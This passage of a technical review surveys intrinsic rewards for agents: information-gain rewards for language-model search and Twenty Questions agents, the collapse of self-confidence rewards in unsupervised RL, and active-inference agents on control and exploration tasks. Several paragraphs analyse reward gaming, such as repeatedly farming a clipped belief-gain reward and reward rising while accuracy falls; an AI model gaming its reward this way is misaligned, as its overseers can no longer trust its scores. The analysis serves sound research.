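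Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using Google, with at most ten turns. They scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones (the F1 score) on seven question sets. The 7B model averaged 60.2, against 51.9 for GRPO with only the final-answer reward and 53.9 for DeepResearcher, the best earlier search agent in the comparison. The gain was larger for the 3B model, from 32.3 to 48.9. When every attempt at a question fails, which happens more often with a small model, the final-answer rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, but the turn rewards can still show which attempt got closer.

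Without the final-answer reward, models trained on the information-gain reward still scored 53.5 (7B) and 34.6 (3B), slightly better than GRPO. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does not learn to exploit the reward. The formula makes exploitation harder because it rewards confidence only in the answer key's answer, but this also makes the agent depend on the key. One training question asked who wrote *Childhood*, without saying which book of that name. The model found Nathalie Sarraute, who did write one, but received −0.81 because the key listed someone else.

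Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, applied a similar reward to Twenty Questions. The agent asks yes-or-no questions about a secret word, and another language model answers. If $b_t$ is the probability the agent gives to the secret word after turn $t$, the turn's reward is

$$r_t=r_{\text{end}}+\lambda\max\!\Big(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},0\Big)+r_{\text{penalty}},$$

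where $r_{\text{end}}$ rewards a correct final guess and the penalty discourages repeated questions, long games and bad formatting. On 433 unseen words, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 33.7% of games. It managed 24.4% when trained with StarPO, a version of GRPO for multi-turn tasks that rewards only the whole game, and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 670 billion parameters, managed 14.4%. The trained 4B model also beat the StarPO version by 28.5 percentage points in a murder-mystery game and by 11.1 points in simulated customer service, without training on either.

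Training worked best with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5 or above. Taking the maximum with zero gave the most stable training of the variants tested, but in principle it lets the agent collect reward repeatedly for the same gain in belief. If the agent's belief in the right word goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again, it earns the reward for both rises and loses nothing for the fall. The penalties and the low weight presumably keep this from being worthwhile.

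It is also unclear how the reward improved play in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its success rate rose from 16.5% with StarPO to 24.8%, but the probability it assigned to the secret word grew no faster over a game than before. Only the 4-billion-parameter model showed the faster belief updates that the reward is meant to produce.

Other designs measure a separate model's belief or do without a known answer. *TIPS* measures the correct answer's likelihood under a separate teacher model and reports an F1 score 13.6% higher than that of PPO, another standard algorithm, on seven question sets. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the difference between the agent's next action and what it would have done if the latest feedback had been hidden. It also rewards completing the task, and reports results 14% to 16% better than GRPO-based methods. The task reward matters because misleading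 feedback can change an agent's actions as much as helpful feedback can. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) groups the model's own final answers by meaning and rewards turns that lead towards the groups it rates as most reliable. The paper warns that a wrong answer can become the majority if the model has a consistent bias or its searches return misleading evidence.

### Collapse under longer training

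Agarwal and colleagues stopped all their reinforcement-learning runs early, based on validation results, so their scores do not show what happens if training continues. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for longer, rewarding answers that matched the majority of its own attempts. At first it matched or beat a model trained on known answers. Later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They also tuned four settings for each of five confidence or agreement rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly all combinations. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

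Their mathematical analysis explains the direction of this drift. With a majority-vote reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the current policy, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta=1$, three ideal updates raise an answer's probability from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move the policy only part of the way to the ideal one. If the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is right.

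He and colleagues also used a confidence reward to train the model separately on each of 25 problems. The model's top answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right on only three of them, and on the other 22 the model became more confident in its original answer. Yet training on six problems where the most rewarded attempt was mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two other problems. Sharpening a model's answers to some problems can evidently also sharpen its answers to others where it already leans towards the right answer.

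How a model fails depends on the reward formula. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a probability of 0.35 and a hundred have less than 0.0001. Rewarding low average entropy per token led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Agarwal and colleagues define their rewards as sums, which don't favour padding in this way. Repetition is a form of the dark-room problem, since the model observes the text it has already written and can make its observations more predictable by repeating itself. The problem is milder in creative writing, where confidence rewards push models towards formulaic text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

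In the worst cases, a model gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) tries to explain why He and colleagues found training stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. Some parameters affect only one problem, while others, such as a general preference for a certain number, affect all of them. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameters receive only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameters receive all of it. Adding problems therefore gives a small shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle.

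In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers, and training rewards the majority of three attempts. If $p$ is the probability of the preferred answer, the average push towards it is $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which peaks at $F^\star\approx0.096$ when $p$ is about 0.79. Collapse sets in above roughly

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln(F^\star/F)}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial shared bias and $\lambda$ now measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem. A model that starts at $p=0.55$ would collapse with about a tenth as many problems as one that starts at 0.70. Above 0.79, a small shared bias dies out. In a small Transformer (the type of network used in language models), removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse again. Ding's predictions for individual runs were less successful, because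 the couplings between problems changed during training.

### Attempts to prevent it

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026), each run ends when validation accuracy peaks, because the model would collapse if training continued until it settled. This method still needs correct answers to measure validation accuracy. It also cannot help a model that gets worse from the start, as Llama3.1-8B did under every unsupervised reward in that paper. He and colleagues recommend confidence rewards mainly for small, specialised sets of problems. For larger-scale training, they favour outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof.

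Ding tried a bonus for giving varied answers across a batch of problems. A large enough bonus stopped the model from favouring one answer overall, but the collapse took another form and accuracy still suffered. This bonus can be compared with IC2 if each problem is treated as a time step and the average answer distribution as the latent visitation. By the earlier split of the visitation entropy, rewarding certainty on each problem and variety across problems, with equal weight, then gives the average IC2 reward with its sign reversed. The opposite sign makes sense because different questions should have different answers, whereas an object that an agent has stopped should stay where it is.

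Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. The Brier score does this by penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is 0.98 for a wrong answer given with 99% confidence and 0.04 for a right one given with 80%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes runs in which a small Qwen model's stated confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of updates while its accuracy improved. The model had probably treated a scale from 0 to 100 as one from 0 to 10, and early in training, when most answers were wrong, low confidence was penalised less. The resulting underconfidence made the stated confidence as uninformative as overconfidence would have.

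In a simulated task, the designer may be able to calculate the correct belief and use it instead of the agent's own. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents against a teacher that acts on this exact belief, so an agent gains nothing by stating a confident belief. The teacher favours answering only once the evidence has ruled out all but one answer, and the training mainly teaches agents not to answer too early.

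### What carries over to agents with world models

The collapse in language models depends on the same parameters producing both actions and beliefs, which lets a reward for confidence change the beliefs directly. A model solving a mathematics problem on its own also receives no new evidence. Training IC2's policy, by contrast, does not directly change its world model, so a reward for confidence cannot by itself make the agent more certain, though its beliefs can still be wrong for other reasons.

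The need for an outside check does carry over, since the agent's own reward looked good in both cases. He and colleagues could detect the collapse because they had the correct answers, just as the simulator's record of true positions showed how little some of the box-trapping agents had stabilised.

The successes of the information-gain rewards carry over less well to questions about control, because these agents can gather information but have nothing to stabilise except their own text. A secret word stays the same whatever the agent asks, and searching for a book's author does not change who wrote it. With the object that jumps among four cells, the designer would have to choose what to compare each sighting with. If the designer chooses the agent's prediction just before it looks, the reward favours watching the object, as state information gain does. If the designer chooses the agent's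 belief after the previous sighting, about where the object was then, watching the object and stopping it both earn zero once the agent knows where it is. Neither choice gives the agent a reason to stop the object.

A partial exception is ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator in which agents move objects around. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) reports 89.1% success there with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its method is based on "belief revision", where the belief is a running estimate used to divide credit for the final result among the agent's turns. The agent is not rewarded for being certain where the objects are or for keeping them there.

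## Can expected-free-energy agents match ordinary reinforcement learning on control tasks?

On simple control tasks, expected-free-energy agents have usually done about as well as basic reinforcement-learning algorithms, and sometimes better. These tasks provide an outside check that a reward for confidence lacks, because an experimenter can measure how long a pole stayed upright without relying on the agent's beliefs.

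Control tasks are less useful for finding out why an agent did well. When a designer takes the preferences from a task's reward, the preference term is the expected reward. Without its information-seeking term, such an agent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, so that term may have contributed nothing to a good score. Most of these tasks also give an agent nothing to stabilise beyond what it is already rewarded for controlling.

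### A target built into the latent state

*Deep Active Inference* (Ueltzhöffer, 2018) trained an early deep agent on the mountain car problem. A car starts at the bottom of a valley, at position −0.5, and has to reach position 1.0 on the slope to its right. Its engine can push with a force of at most 0.03, but partway up the slope gravity pulls it back with a force of 0.05, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent senses its position (with some noise), a distorted copy of the position, and its engine setting, but it has to infer its speed from successive readings.

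There was no reward. Ueltzhöffer tied one of the agent's ten latent variables to the sensed position, divided by ten, and fixed what the world model expected of that variable. For the last 10 steps of each 30-step episode, the model predicted a value of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, wherever the car had been before. If the car is still at its starting point, the agent's belief is centred on −0.05 with the same standard deviation, and the KL divergence between belief and prediction is

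$$\frac{(0.1-(-0.05))^2}{2\times 0.01^2}=112.5\text{ nats per step}.$$

Because the variable is tied to the sensor, the agent can lower this cost only by moving the car, not by falsely believing that it has arrived.

The agent minimises variational free energy summed over the episode, not expected free energy. Computing variational free energy requires real observations, so the agent cannot use it to score a plan in advance. Ueltzhöffer avoided this problem by using evolution strategies, a method that tests many random variations of a network's parameters and shifts the parameters towards the variations that scored best. Each update used 10,000 variations, each run for one episode.

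At first the agent drove straight at the hill and got stuck. After about 250 updates, or 2.5 million episodes, it learned that backing up helped. After 30,000 updates, which took under 3.5 hours on one graphics card, it swung briefly to the left, drove up to the target and stayed there, using just enough force to balance the pull of the slope.

This amounts to reinforcement learning with negative free energy as the reward. Ueltzhöffer suggests that the agent also becomes curious, because it gains from improving its model of the world. But the objective has no information-seeking term, and its KL divergence penalizes any unexpected change of belief. The trained agent also kept closely to one route, so its world model learned little about much else. When Ueltzhöffer used the model to simulate the usual actions delayed by ten steps, it predicted that the car would sit still at first despite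 a strong push to the left.

Ueltzhöffer did not compare the agent with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The hill never moves, so the agent can stabilise only the car's position, which the built-in target already specifies. Without a target, Ueltzhöffer expects such an agent to settle into whatever stable equilibrium it can find, much like an agent in a dark room.

### A critic for long-run free energy

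An agent that scores plans one by one soon runs out of time, since even two actions over 20 steps give more than a million plans. Millidge (2019), in *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients*, borrowed the usual solution from reinforcement learning. A network called a critic learns to estimate the total expected free energy that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its training target comes from a recursion like the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses for rewards:

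$$G(s_t,a_t)=g_t+\mathbb{E}\big[G(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $g_t$ is the score for a single step, which combines the negative reward with an information term. The critic uses its own estimate for the next step in place of the scores of all later steps, so the agent never has to list its possible plans.

A second network is the policy $\pi$. Training moves it towards a distribution that gives more probability to actions with a lower $G$:

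$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(-\gamma G)\big)=\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,G(s,a)-H(\pi)+\text{constant}.$$

The precision $\gamma$ sets how strongly the policy favours the better action. If two actions have scores of −10 and −9 and $\gamma=1$, the ideal policy picks the first 73% of the time. The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the agent's actions are, not how uncertain it is about the world. Millidge points out that reinforcement-learning researchers had already been adding this term to their objectives to encourage exploration.

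Millidge tested the agent on three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments:

- In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it, and gets one point per step up to 500.
- In Acrobot, it swings up a two-jointed pendulum, losing a point for every step before it succeeds.
- In LunarLander, it fires a spacecraft's engines to land on a pad.

All three tasks show the agent the full state, so Millidge left out the networks that infer a latent state from observations.

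Averaged across 20 runs of 15,000 episodes each, the agent's CartPole score rose to the maximum of 500. An actor-critic algorithm, which also has a policy network and a critic, came second, and Q-learning, which has only a critic, came third. The agent also beat both on Acrobot. On LunarLander it roughly matched them but did worse than policy gradients, a method that learns from complete episode scores and needs no critic. Millidge attributes this last result to errors in the critic.

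Every algorithm reached 500 in most CartPole runs, but in others the policy suddenly put all its probability on one action and the pole fell almost at once. The average score therefore depends mostly on how many runs avoided this collapse. For example, if 16 of 20 runs score 500 and four score nearly zero, the average is about 400, although no run scores near 400.

Millidge then removed the agent's information term, which made little or no difference on any of the three tasks. Also removing the entropy term lowered the average CartPole score to about that of actor-critic. The entropy term had kept policy collapses from becoming permanent, but it did not prevent them, and scores still swung between 500 and almost nothing. A fairer comparison would have used an actor-critic algorithm with the same entropy term.

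The information term had little effect for two reasons. In these tasks it measured how far the next state differed from the transition network's prediction. The network learned to predict CartPole long before the critic and policy settled, and from then on the term was tiny compared with the reward of one point per step. The tasks also require skilful movement more than exploration.

CartPole directly rewards the agent for stabilising a pole that would otherwise fall, so the result does not show that expected free energy encourages stabilising behaviour. In Acrobot and LunarLander, the agent controls only its own pendulum or spacecraft.

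### Tree search and a network of habits

Millidge's critic quickly estimates the future, whereas the agent built by Fountas and colleagues simulates possible futures in detail before it acts. Its score combines the preference term, state information gain and model information gain. To compute these terms, the agent simulates an action, predicts the next latent state, generates the image it would then see, and calculates how certain it would be after seeing that image.

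Estimating model information gain requires a measure of the agent's uncertainty about its networks' parameters. Fountas and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Each selection gives a slightly different network, and the agent treats these networks as samples of what the right parameters might be. It then compares the entropy of their combined prediction with the average entropy of their separate predictions.

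Suppose one dropout sample gives a pixel a 90% chance of being white and another gives it a 10% chance. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is what the agent could learn about its parameters by looking. If both samples predict 50%, the difference is zero. The pixel is just as unpredictable, but the agent expects to learn nothing from it. The method can therefore distinguish ignorance from noise, provided the dropout samples disagree where the model is ignorant.

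The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of imagined futures from the present state. In each loop, the agent follows one path through the tree, adds a new branch, computes its expected free energy and updates the scores of all the states along the path. It favours actions with good scores so far, plus a bonus of

$$\frac{Q(a\mid s)}{1+N(a,s)},$$

where $N$ counts how often the search has already tried the action in that state. $Q$ comes from a "habit" network, trained to predict which action the planner will choose. An untried action to which the habit network gives a probability of 0.7 gets a bonus of 0.7, which shrinks to 0.07 after nine tries. When the search ends, the agent picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search tried each one. It can also skip the search and follow the habit network directly, which is much faster.

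The last component is a precision factor $\omega$, which divides the variance of the transition network's predictions. Fountas and colleagues describe it as a form of attention. When the habit network and the planner disagree, the agent presumably does not know the situation well, so $\omega$ should fall. This makes the prediction vaguer and reduces the encoder's penalty for departing from it. However, the formula in the paper makes $\omega$ rise with disagreement. In the sorting task described next, $\omega$ can vary only between 1.5 and 2.5.

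#### Sorting shapes

In the object-sorting task, the agent moves one object at a time around a flat image and takes it across the bottom edge. The reward depends on the object's shape and where it crosses. Fountas and colleagues compared a reward-only agent with three versions of expected free energy. The first used the reward and state information gain, the second used all three terms, and the third used the same terms as the first but gave the reward less weight.

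All four agents collected similar amounts of reward, although the three active-inference agents explored more and predicted rewards better. Their latent variables were more independent of one another than those of agents trained without the precision factor. Fountas and colleagues suggest that this independence may explain the better predictions.

The information terms had little chance to help in this comparison. The agents looked only one step ahead, while information usually helps later, when the agent can act on it. They may have been limited to one step because of computing time, since producing the learning and performance curves took 10 hours per agent with one-step planning and about four days with full tree search. The agent also sees the whole scene, and the object moves only when the agent moves it, so there was little to find out and nothing to stabilise.

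Fountas and colleagues varied the amount of planning. Their agent can stop searching early if the probability of its top action exceeds an even split by more than a set threshold. The agent did best with a threshold of about 0.8. With four actions, an even split gives each a probability of 0.25, so the difference cannot exceed 0.75. By the published rule, the best agent therefore always used its full 300 loops.

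#### Looking for green objects

In the Animal-AI task, where the agent approaches green objects and avoids red ones, it did best with only 16 search loops. Imagining more futures may not help if the world model predicts them inaccurately.

When Fountas and colleagues blanked the agent's view at random, it maintained its performance for longer with a lower threshold for stopping the search. This would make sense if long searches rely more on predictions that have started to become inaccurate.

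Training on the agent's own experience took eight days, so for the reported results Fountas and colleagues trained on data from a scripted rule that moved towards the greenest pixels. This took about nine hours, but the training data already contained much of the solution. A habit network that learns to copy the actions in such data will learn to head for green objects whether or not expected free energy favours doing so. Scores for the rule itself, and for a reward-only planner with the same networks, would help separate out the planner's contribution. The published results instead vary the planner's settings and the length of the blackouts.

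The task description mentions no moving object that the agent could stop. The task involves more hidden information than the sorting task, but the lights-off trials do not show that the agent looked around to learn something.

Fountas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the full expected-free-energy score has any advantage over reward seeking when the goal is to maximise reward. They built the agent mainly as a model of biological cognition and chose not to compete with the best reinforcement-learning systems.

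### Cameras and noisy sensors

An information-seeking term should help more when the agent cannot see the full state. In *Deep Active Inference for Partially Observable MDPs*, Van der Himst and Lanillos (2020) gave a version of Millidge's agent a camera view of CartPole. They first trained an encoder and decoder to compress and reconstruct the images. The agent then acted on a 32-dimensional Gaussian belief computed from the last four frames, which are enough to show how fast the pole is moving.

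Each active-inference agent ran ten times for 5,000 episodes and was compared with deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a deep network. With access to the true state, the active-inference agent scored much higher and varied less from run to run. With images instead, both agents learned less well and scored similarly.

The first result may partly reflect different settings. Deep Q-learning used a discount factor of 0.98, which makes a reward 100 steps away count for 13% of its value, while the active-inference agent used 0.99, which makes it count for 37%. The critics' learning rates also differed by a factor of ten. In the comparison with images, the two agents had the same discount factor and the same learning rate for image processing, and the advantage disappeared. But the images also made the task harder, so this does not prove that the settings caused the advantage.

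There is a more basic problem with the information term. Van der Himst and Lanillos give the score for one step as

$$g=-r+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,q(z\mid o)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the belief before the observation and $q(z\mid o)$ the belief after it. The agent prefers actions with a low score, so the plus sign makes a change of belief a cost. Expected free energy should subtract the information gain. In the two-room example, the first sensor reading should improve the score by 0.53 bits, but this formula makes it worse by 0.74 bits. Millidge's score has the same form, although Millidge describes the term as a kind of curiosity.

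These agents learned to avoid surprising observations, unless the programs differ from the formulas. That might help in CartPole, since an upright pole is easier to predict than a falling one. A good score would then not be evidence in favour of information seeking.

*Deep Active Inference for Pixel-Based Discrete Control* (van Hoeffelen and Lanillos, 2021) tested an agent on a car-racing game, again using only images. The agent learned to represent the scene and to drive at the same time. It matched deep Q-learning but did worse than other agents with world models. The second comparison is more informative because those agents also had a learned model. As in CartPole, the agent controls its own vehicle, and the track stays fixed.

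Malekzadeh and Plataniotis (2022), in *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to handle both continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a robot's joint, and incomplete, noisy observations. Their objective sums reward, information gain and the entropy of the policy over an unlimited future. The policy chooses each action from the agent's current belief instead of following a fixed plan, so it avoids the weakness that sometimes made standard planning miss the cue in the random maze.

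They proved that alternating between estimating this objective and improving the policy leads to the best policy, extending a known result for fully observed tasks. They then turned the method into an actor-critic algorithm and tested it on Roboschool, a set of simulated robot tasks, with parts of the state hidden and noise added. They report that it learned from less experience than existing methods and reached better final scores.

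Such a result is more relevant than one on CartPole, because the agent faces real uncertainty. But the objective differs from plain reward seeking by including both information gain and policy entropy, and Millidge's results show that policy entropy alone can account for an advantage. To tell which of them helped, one would have to remove the information gain and keep the entropy. The uncertainty is also about the state of the simulated robot task, where the reward already specifies what the robot should do.

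### Distributional Active Inference

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference has not yet brought major practical gains to reinforcement learning, and that most attempts have ended up with exploration bonuses that were already familiar. Their agent, DAIF, has no model of how the world changes and does not imagine future observations.

It builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts the whole range of future returns, not only their average. An action that always returns 50 points has the same average as one that returns 0 or 100 with equal probability, but the critic can predict a different distribution for each. The critic learns quantiles, values that a given share of outcomes falls below. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for predicting one point too low and 0.1 for predicting one point too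 high, so the prediction settles where 90% of outcomes lie below it.

DAIF's critic also learns how large its errors are likely to be for each state, action and quantile. It gives less weight to an error where it predicts large ones, and a penalty keeps it from predicting large errors everywhere. Akgül and colleagues interpret this as learning in a latent space that groups similar situations.

#### What happened to the information gain?

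The link to active inference comes from a new derivation of its objective. Akgül and colleagues replace the observations that the world model predicts with the ones the designer wants, and treat this as an intervention in a causal model, which cuts the connection between observations and latent states. Imagined observations can then no longer change the agent's belief, so the information gain disappears, leaving reward and policy entropy as the objective for choosing actions.

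Akgül and colleagues present this as a simplification that earlier work overlooked. It could equally be a reason to doubt the intervention, since Millidge and colleagues criticised earlier derivations for a similar assumption. The result differs greatly from the three-term score that Fountas and colleagues used.

Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that DAIF has no explicit expected-free-energy objective and no separate information-seeking term. They argue that information seeking arises indirectly, through the critic's uncertainty about the size of its errors. But in the published algorithm for robot control, the policy maximises only the predicted return, and exploration comes from random noise added to its actions. The learned uncertainty affects how the critic learns, but the agent isn't rewarded for informative observations.

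#### Results on 19 tasks

The main tests cover 19 simulated control tasks. Seven use soft robots from the EvoGym collection, seven use robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, and five use the same suite but give the agent only images. Akgül and colleagues ran each method ten times per task, or five times for the image tasks. The most informative baseline is DTD3, a distributional agent they built by removing only the active-inference part of DAIF. The other baselines are DSAC (also distributional), DRND (which has an exploration bonus) and, for the image tasks only, DrQ-v2.

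The table shows average final scores on seven of the tasks, chosen to include some where DAIF did not have the best score. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | DTD3 | Best other baseline | DAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robot climbs steps | 5.08 | 1.62 | 8.35 |
| Soft robot catches a falling box | −3.27 | −3.58 | −2.22 |
| Soft robot crosses a pit | 2.85 | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Dog runs | 260 | 185 | 382 |
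| Cheetah runs | 686 | 819 | 816 |
| Four-legged robot runs, from images | 796 | 762 | 833 |
| Finger turns an object, from images | 883 | 965 | 921 |

DAIF had the highest average final score on 12 of the 19 tasks and beat DTD3 on 17, although one of those differences was negligible. Some gains were large, such as 47% on the running dog, which has more state variables than any other robot in the suite. DAIF took about 12% more computing time than DTD3.

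The choice of tasks probably makes the average advantage look larger. Akgül and colleagues left out three EvoGym tasks because the algorithms had performed similarly on them in early trials. This is a sensible way to find tasks that separate the methods, but the average then excludes tasks where they differ little.

DAIF also did clearly better than DreamerV3, a recent version of the world-model agent Dreamer, on three of the five image tasks after one million steps, and slightly worse on the other two. On the four-legged robot task, it scored 813 against DreamerV3's 617. An agent that draws partly on active inference can therefore compete with strong modern methods as well as with basic Q-learning.

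Akgül and colleagues also tried a version of DAIF based on an algorithm that rewards policy entropy. It did worse on all three tasks they tested, with the dog's score falling from 382 to 300. They think the extra randomness duplicated exploration the agent was already getting in other ways. In Millidge's agent, the entropy term had been the most important part, so how much it helps evidently depends on the rest of the algorithm.

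A further test used small grid worlds based on RiverSwim, in which an agent must move against a current to reach the most desired state. In one version, the agent saw two coordinates, but a single hidden combination of them determined what happened. As the grid grew, a model-based agent and an ordinary distributional agent stopped finding the goal, while DAIF continued to reach it. In the original one-dimensional version, where there was nothing to simplify, all three agents performed similarly at long distances. This fits the claim that DAIF benefits from grouping similar situations, which is a different benefit from seeking information.

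In most of the 19 tasks, the robot has to control its own body. A few tasks include another moving object, such as the falling box, but the robot is rewarded for dealing with it. In another task, the target changes position during the episode and the robot can only follow it. No task has a moving object that the robot could stop without being rewarded for it, the way the IC2 agent stopped the dots in TwoRoom.

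## Does the information-seeking term improve exploration?

Researchers isolate the effect of the information-seeking term by running the same agent with and without it. Sparse-reward tasks are most useful for this comparison because the agent receives no reward until it reaches a goal. Before then, an agent that plans only for reward has no reason to prefer one plan over another, so it finds the goal by chance or not at all. An agent that also values information, however, can search systematically.

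### An ensemble as a measure of ignorance

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, built an agent that plans with the free energy of the expected future, which contains the same information-seeking term as expected free energy. The agent begins with one episode of random actions. For each later episode, it trains an ensemble of neural networks from scratch on all its recorded data. Each network predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The networks learn from different batches of the data, so their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and different in unfamiliar ones.

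The agent estimates model information gain in the same way as Fountas and colleagues' agent, but with the $B$ networks of the ensemble in place of dropout samples. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the estimate is

$$H\Big[\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B p_{\theta_i}(s'\mid s,a)\Big]-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B H\big[p_{\theta_i}(s'\mid s,a)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a prediction. A Gaussian's entropy has an exact formula, but the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians does not, so Tschantz and colleagues estimate it from the distances between sampled predictions.

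Suppose two networks each predict a position. In one place, both predict 0 with a standard deviation of 3. In another, one predicts −1 and the other +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined variance is 9 in the first place and only 1.01 in the second. The information gain is zero in the first place, because both networks predict the same distribution, and $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, in the second, because one observation would show which network is right. An agent seeking variance would therefore go to the first place, and an agent seeking information gain would go to the second.

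The agent chooses actions with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly narrows a distribution over plans. It draws 700 sequences of 30 actions, predicts their outcomes with the ensemble, and scores them. It then fits a new distribution to the best 70 sequences and draws again, for seven rounds in all. The agent carries out only the first action of the resulting plan before planning again.

The score also includes a preference term. The preferred reward is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on the highest reward available, and the predicted reward has the same variance. The penalty for a predicted reward $\hat r$ is therefore $\tfrac12(r_{\max}-\hat r)^2$. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the penalty for missing the goal is 0.5 nats per step, so the agent will pass up the goal on a step where it expects to gain more information than that.

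The full score would also include information gain about the state, but Tschantz and colleagues drop that part because the agent observes the true state in these tasks. The remaining information term rewards the agent for learning the model's parameters, which describe how the world works, rather than for finding out where things are or staying certain. The agent is more like IC2's separate explorer than like the policy IC2 trains to stabilise things. Once the ensemble has learned how an object moves, the agent has no further reason to watch or stop it.

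### One clear gain and one null result

Tschantz and colleagues compared the full agent with two others on sparse-reward tasks. One planned only for reward, and the other planned for reward and high predicted variance. They ran each agent with five random seeds.

In Mountain Car, each agent had 25 episodes of up to 200 steps and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The full agent solved the task in a single episode and kept solving it. On average, the other two agents did not learn it. The reward-only agent stayed among the positions and speeds that random actions reach, while the full agent covered almost all possible positions and speeds.

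In Cup Catch, the agent moves a cup to catch a ball attached to it and is again rewarded only for success. All three versions performed similarly and levelled off after about 20 episodes. Tschantz and colleagues suspect that random actions catch the ball often enough to make directed exploration unnecessary.

The other tests do not isolate the information term. On two tasks with Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot that gets informative rewards at every step, the agent did much better than soft actor-critic (SAC) had done after 100 episodes. SAC is a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions and has no world model, so planning with a model could explain the whole difference. In Ant Maze, which has no reward, the agent covered more of the maze in 35 episodes than an agent acting at random, averaged over four seeds, but almost any systematic explorer should do the same.

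### Curiosity alone can solve the mountain car

*Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (Noel, van Hoof and Millidge, 2021) tested the term on another version of the mountain car problem, with 30 agents of each type. The capsule has an encoder and decoder for a two-dimensional latent state and a recurrent network that predicts how this state changes. It also plans with the cross-entropy method, but learns while it acts instead of retraining between episodes. It completes 150 episodes in about three minutes on one processor core.

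Agents without the information term almost never found the goal. When Noel and colleagues removed the term after a short initial period, some agents kept solving the task and others failed. Agents with only the information term solved it. The preference term, which rewards reaching the goal, was still useful for finding the fastest route, and agents with both terms combined efficient routes with reliable exploration.

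The information-seeking term was enough on its own in this task because an agent reaches the goal at most once per episode, which makes the goal the rarest thing it can observe. But in a building with one useful room and a thousand unfamiliar ones, an agent with only this term would have no reason to return to the useful room.

In this agent, the term is formally a state information gain. It compares the predicted latent state with the belief the encoder would form after an imagined observation. The capsule observes the car's position and speed directly, so little about the car is hidden when the sensors are noise-free. The term may be large in unfamiliar places mainly because the encoder and the prediction network have not yet learned to agree there, in which case it works as a novelty detector. The capsule has only one prediction network, so it cannot use an ensemble to help distinguish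 ignorance from randomness.

Adding noise to the observations did no lasting harm, and the world model improved faster. Noel and colleagues think the noise prevented overfitting. The result shows that the agent tolerates noisy sensors, but not that it would ignore a noisy distraction, because the noise was the same everywhere and no action could lead to more of it.

### Balancing a ball to keep exploring

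A robot task gives stronger evidence because the agent has to learn a difficult skill before it can find any reward. In *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Schneider, Belousov and colleagues (2022) had a simulated robot arm push a ball up a tilted table to a target zone at the top. The arm has to keep the ball balanced against its finger all the way up. If the ball rolls off, the robot cannot try again until the next episode. A harder version adds holes that trap the ball, so the robot has to steer it around two corners.

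The full agent solved both versions. Without the information term, it did not find the target within 10,000 episodes on the plain table or 30,000 on the table with holes, and neither did SAC. Maps of the ball's positions, from one run per version, show that the agent without the term rarely got past the lower holes.

Schneider, Belousov and colleagues added two more baselines in a later paper, *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022). PETS is a planner that also uses an ensemble but optimizes only reward, and MBPO trains a policy partly on a model's predictions. Every baseline failed on both tables, while the agent with the information term consistently solved the plain table.

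Experiments on the table with holes compared ordinary model information gain with lautum information, which swaps the old and new beliefs in the KL divergence. The swap gives more credit for observations that would rule out a model the agent thought likely. The agent found the target within 1.5 million steps in every run with ordinary information gain and in four of the five runs with lautum information.

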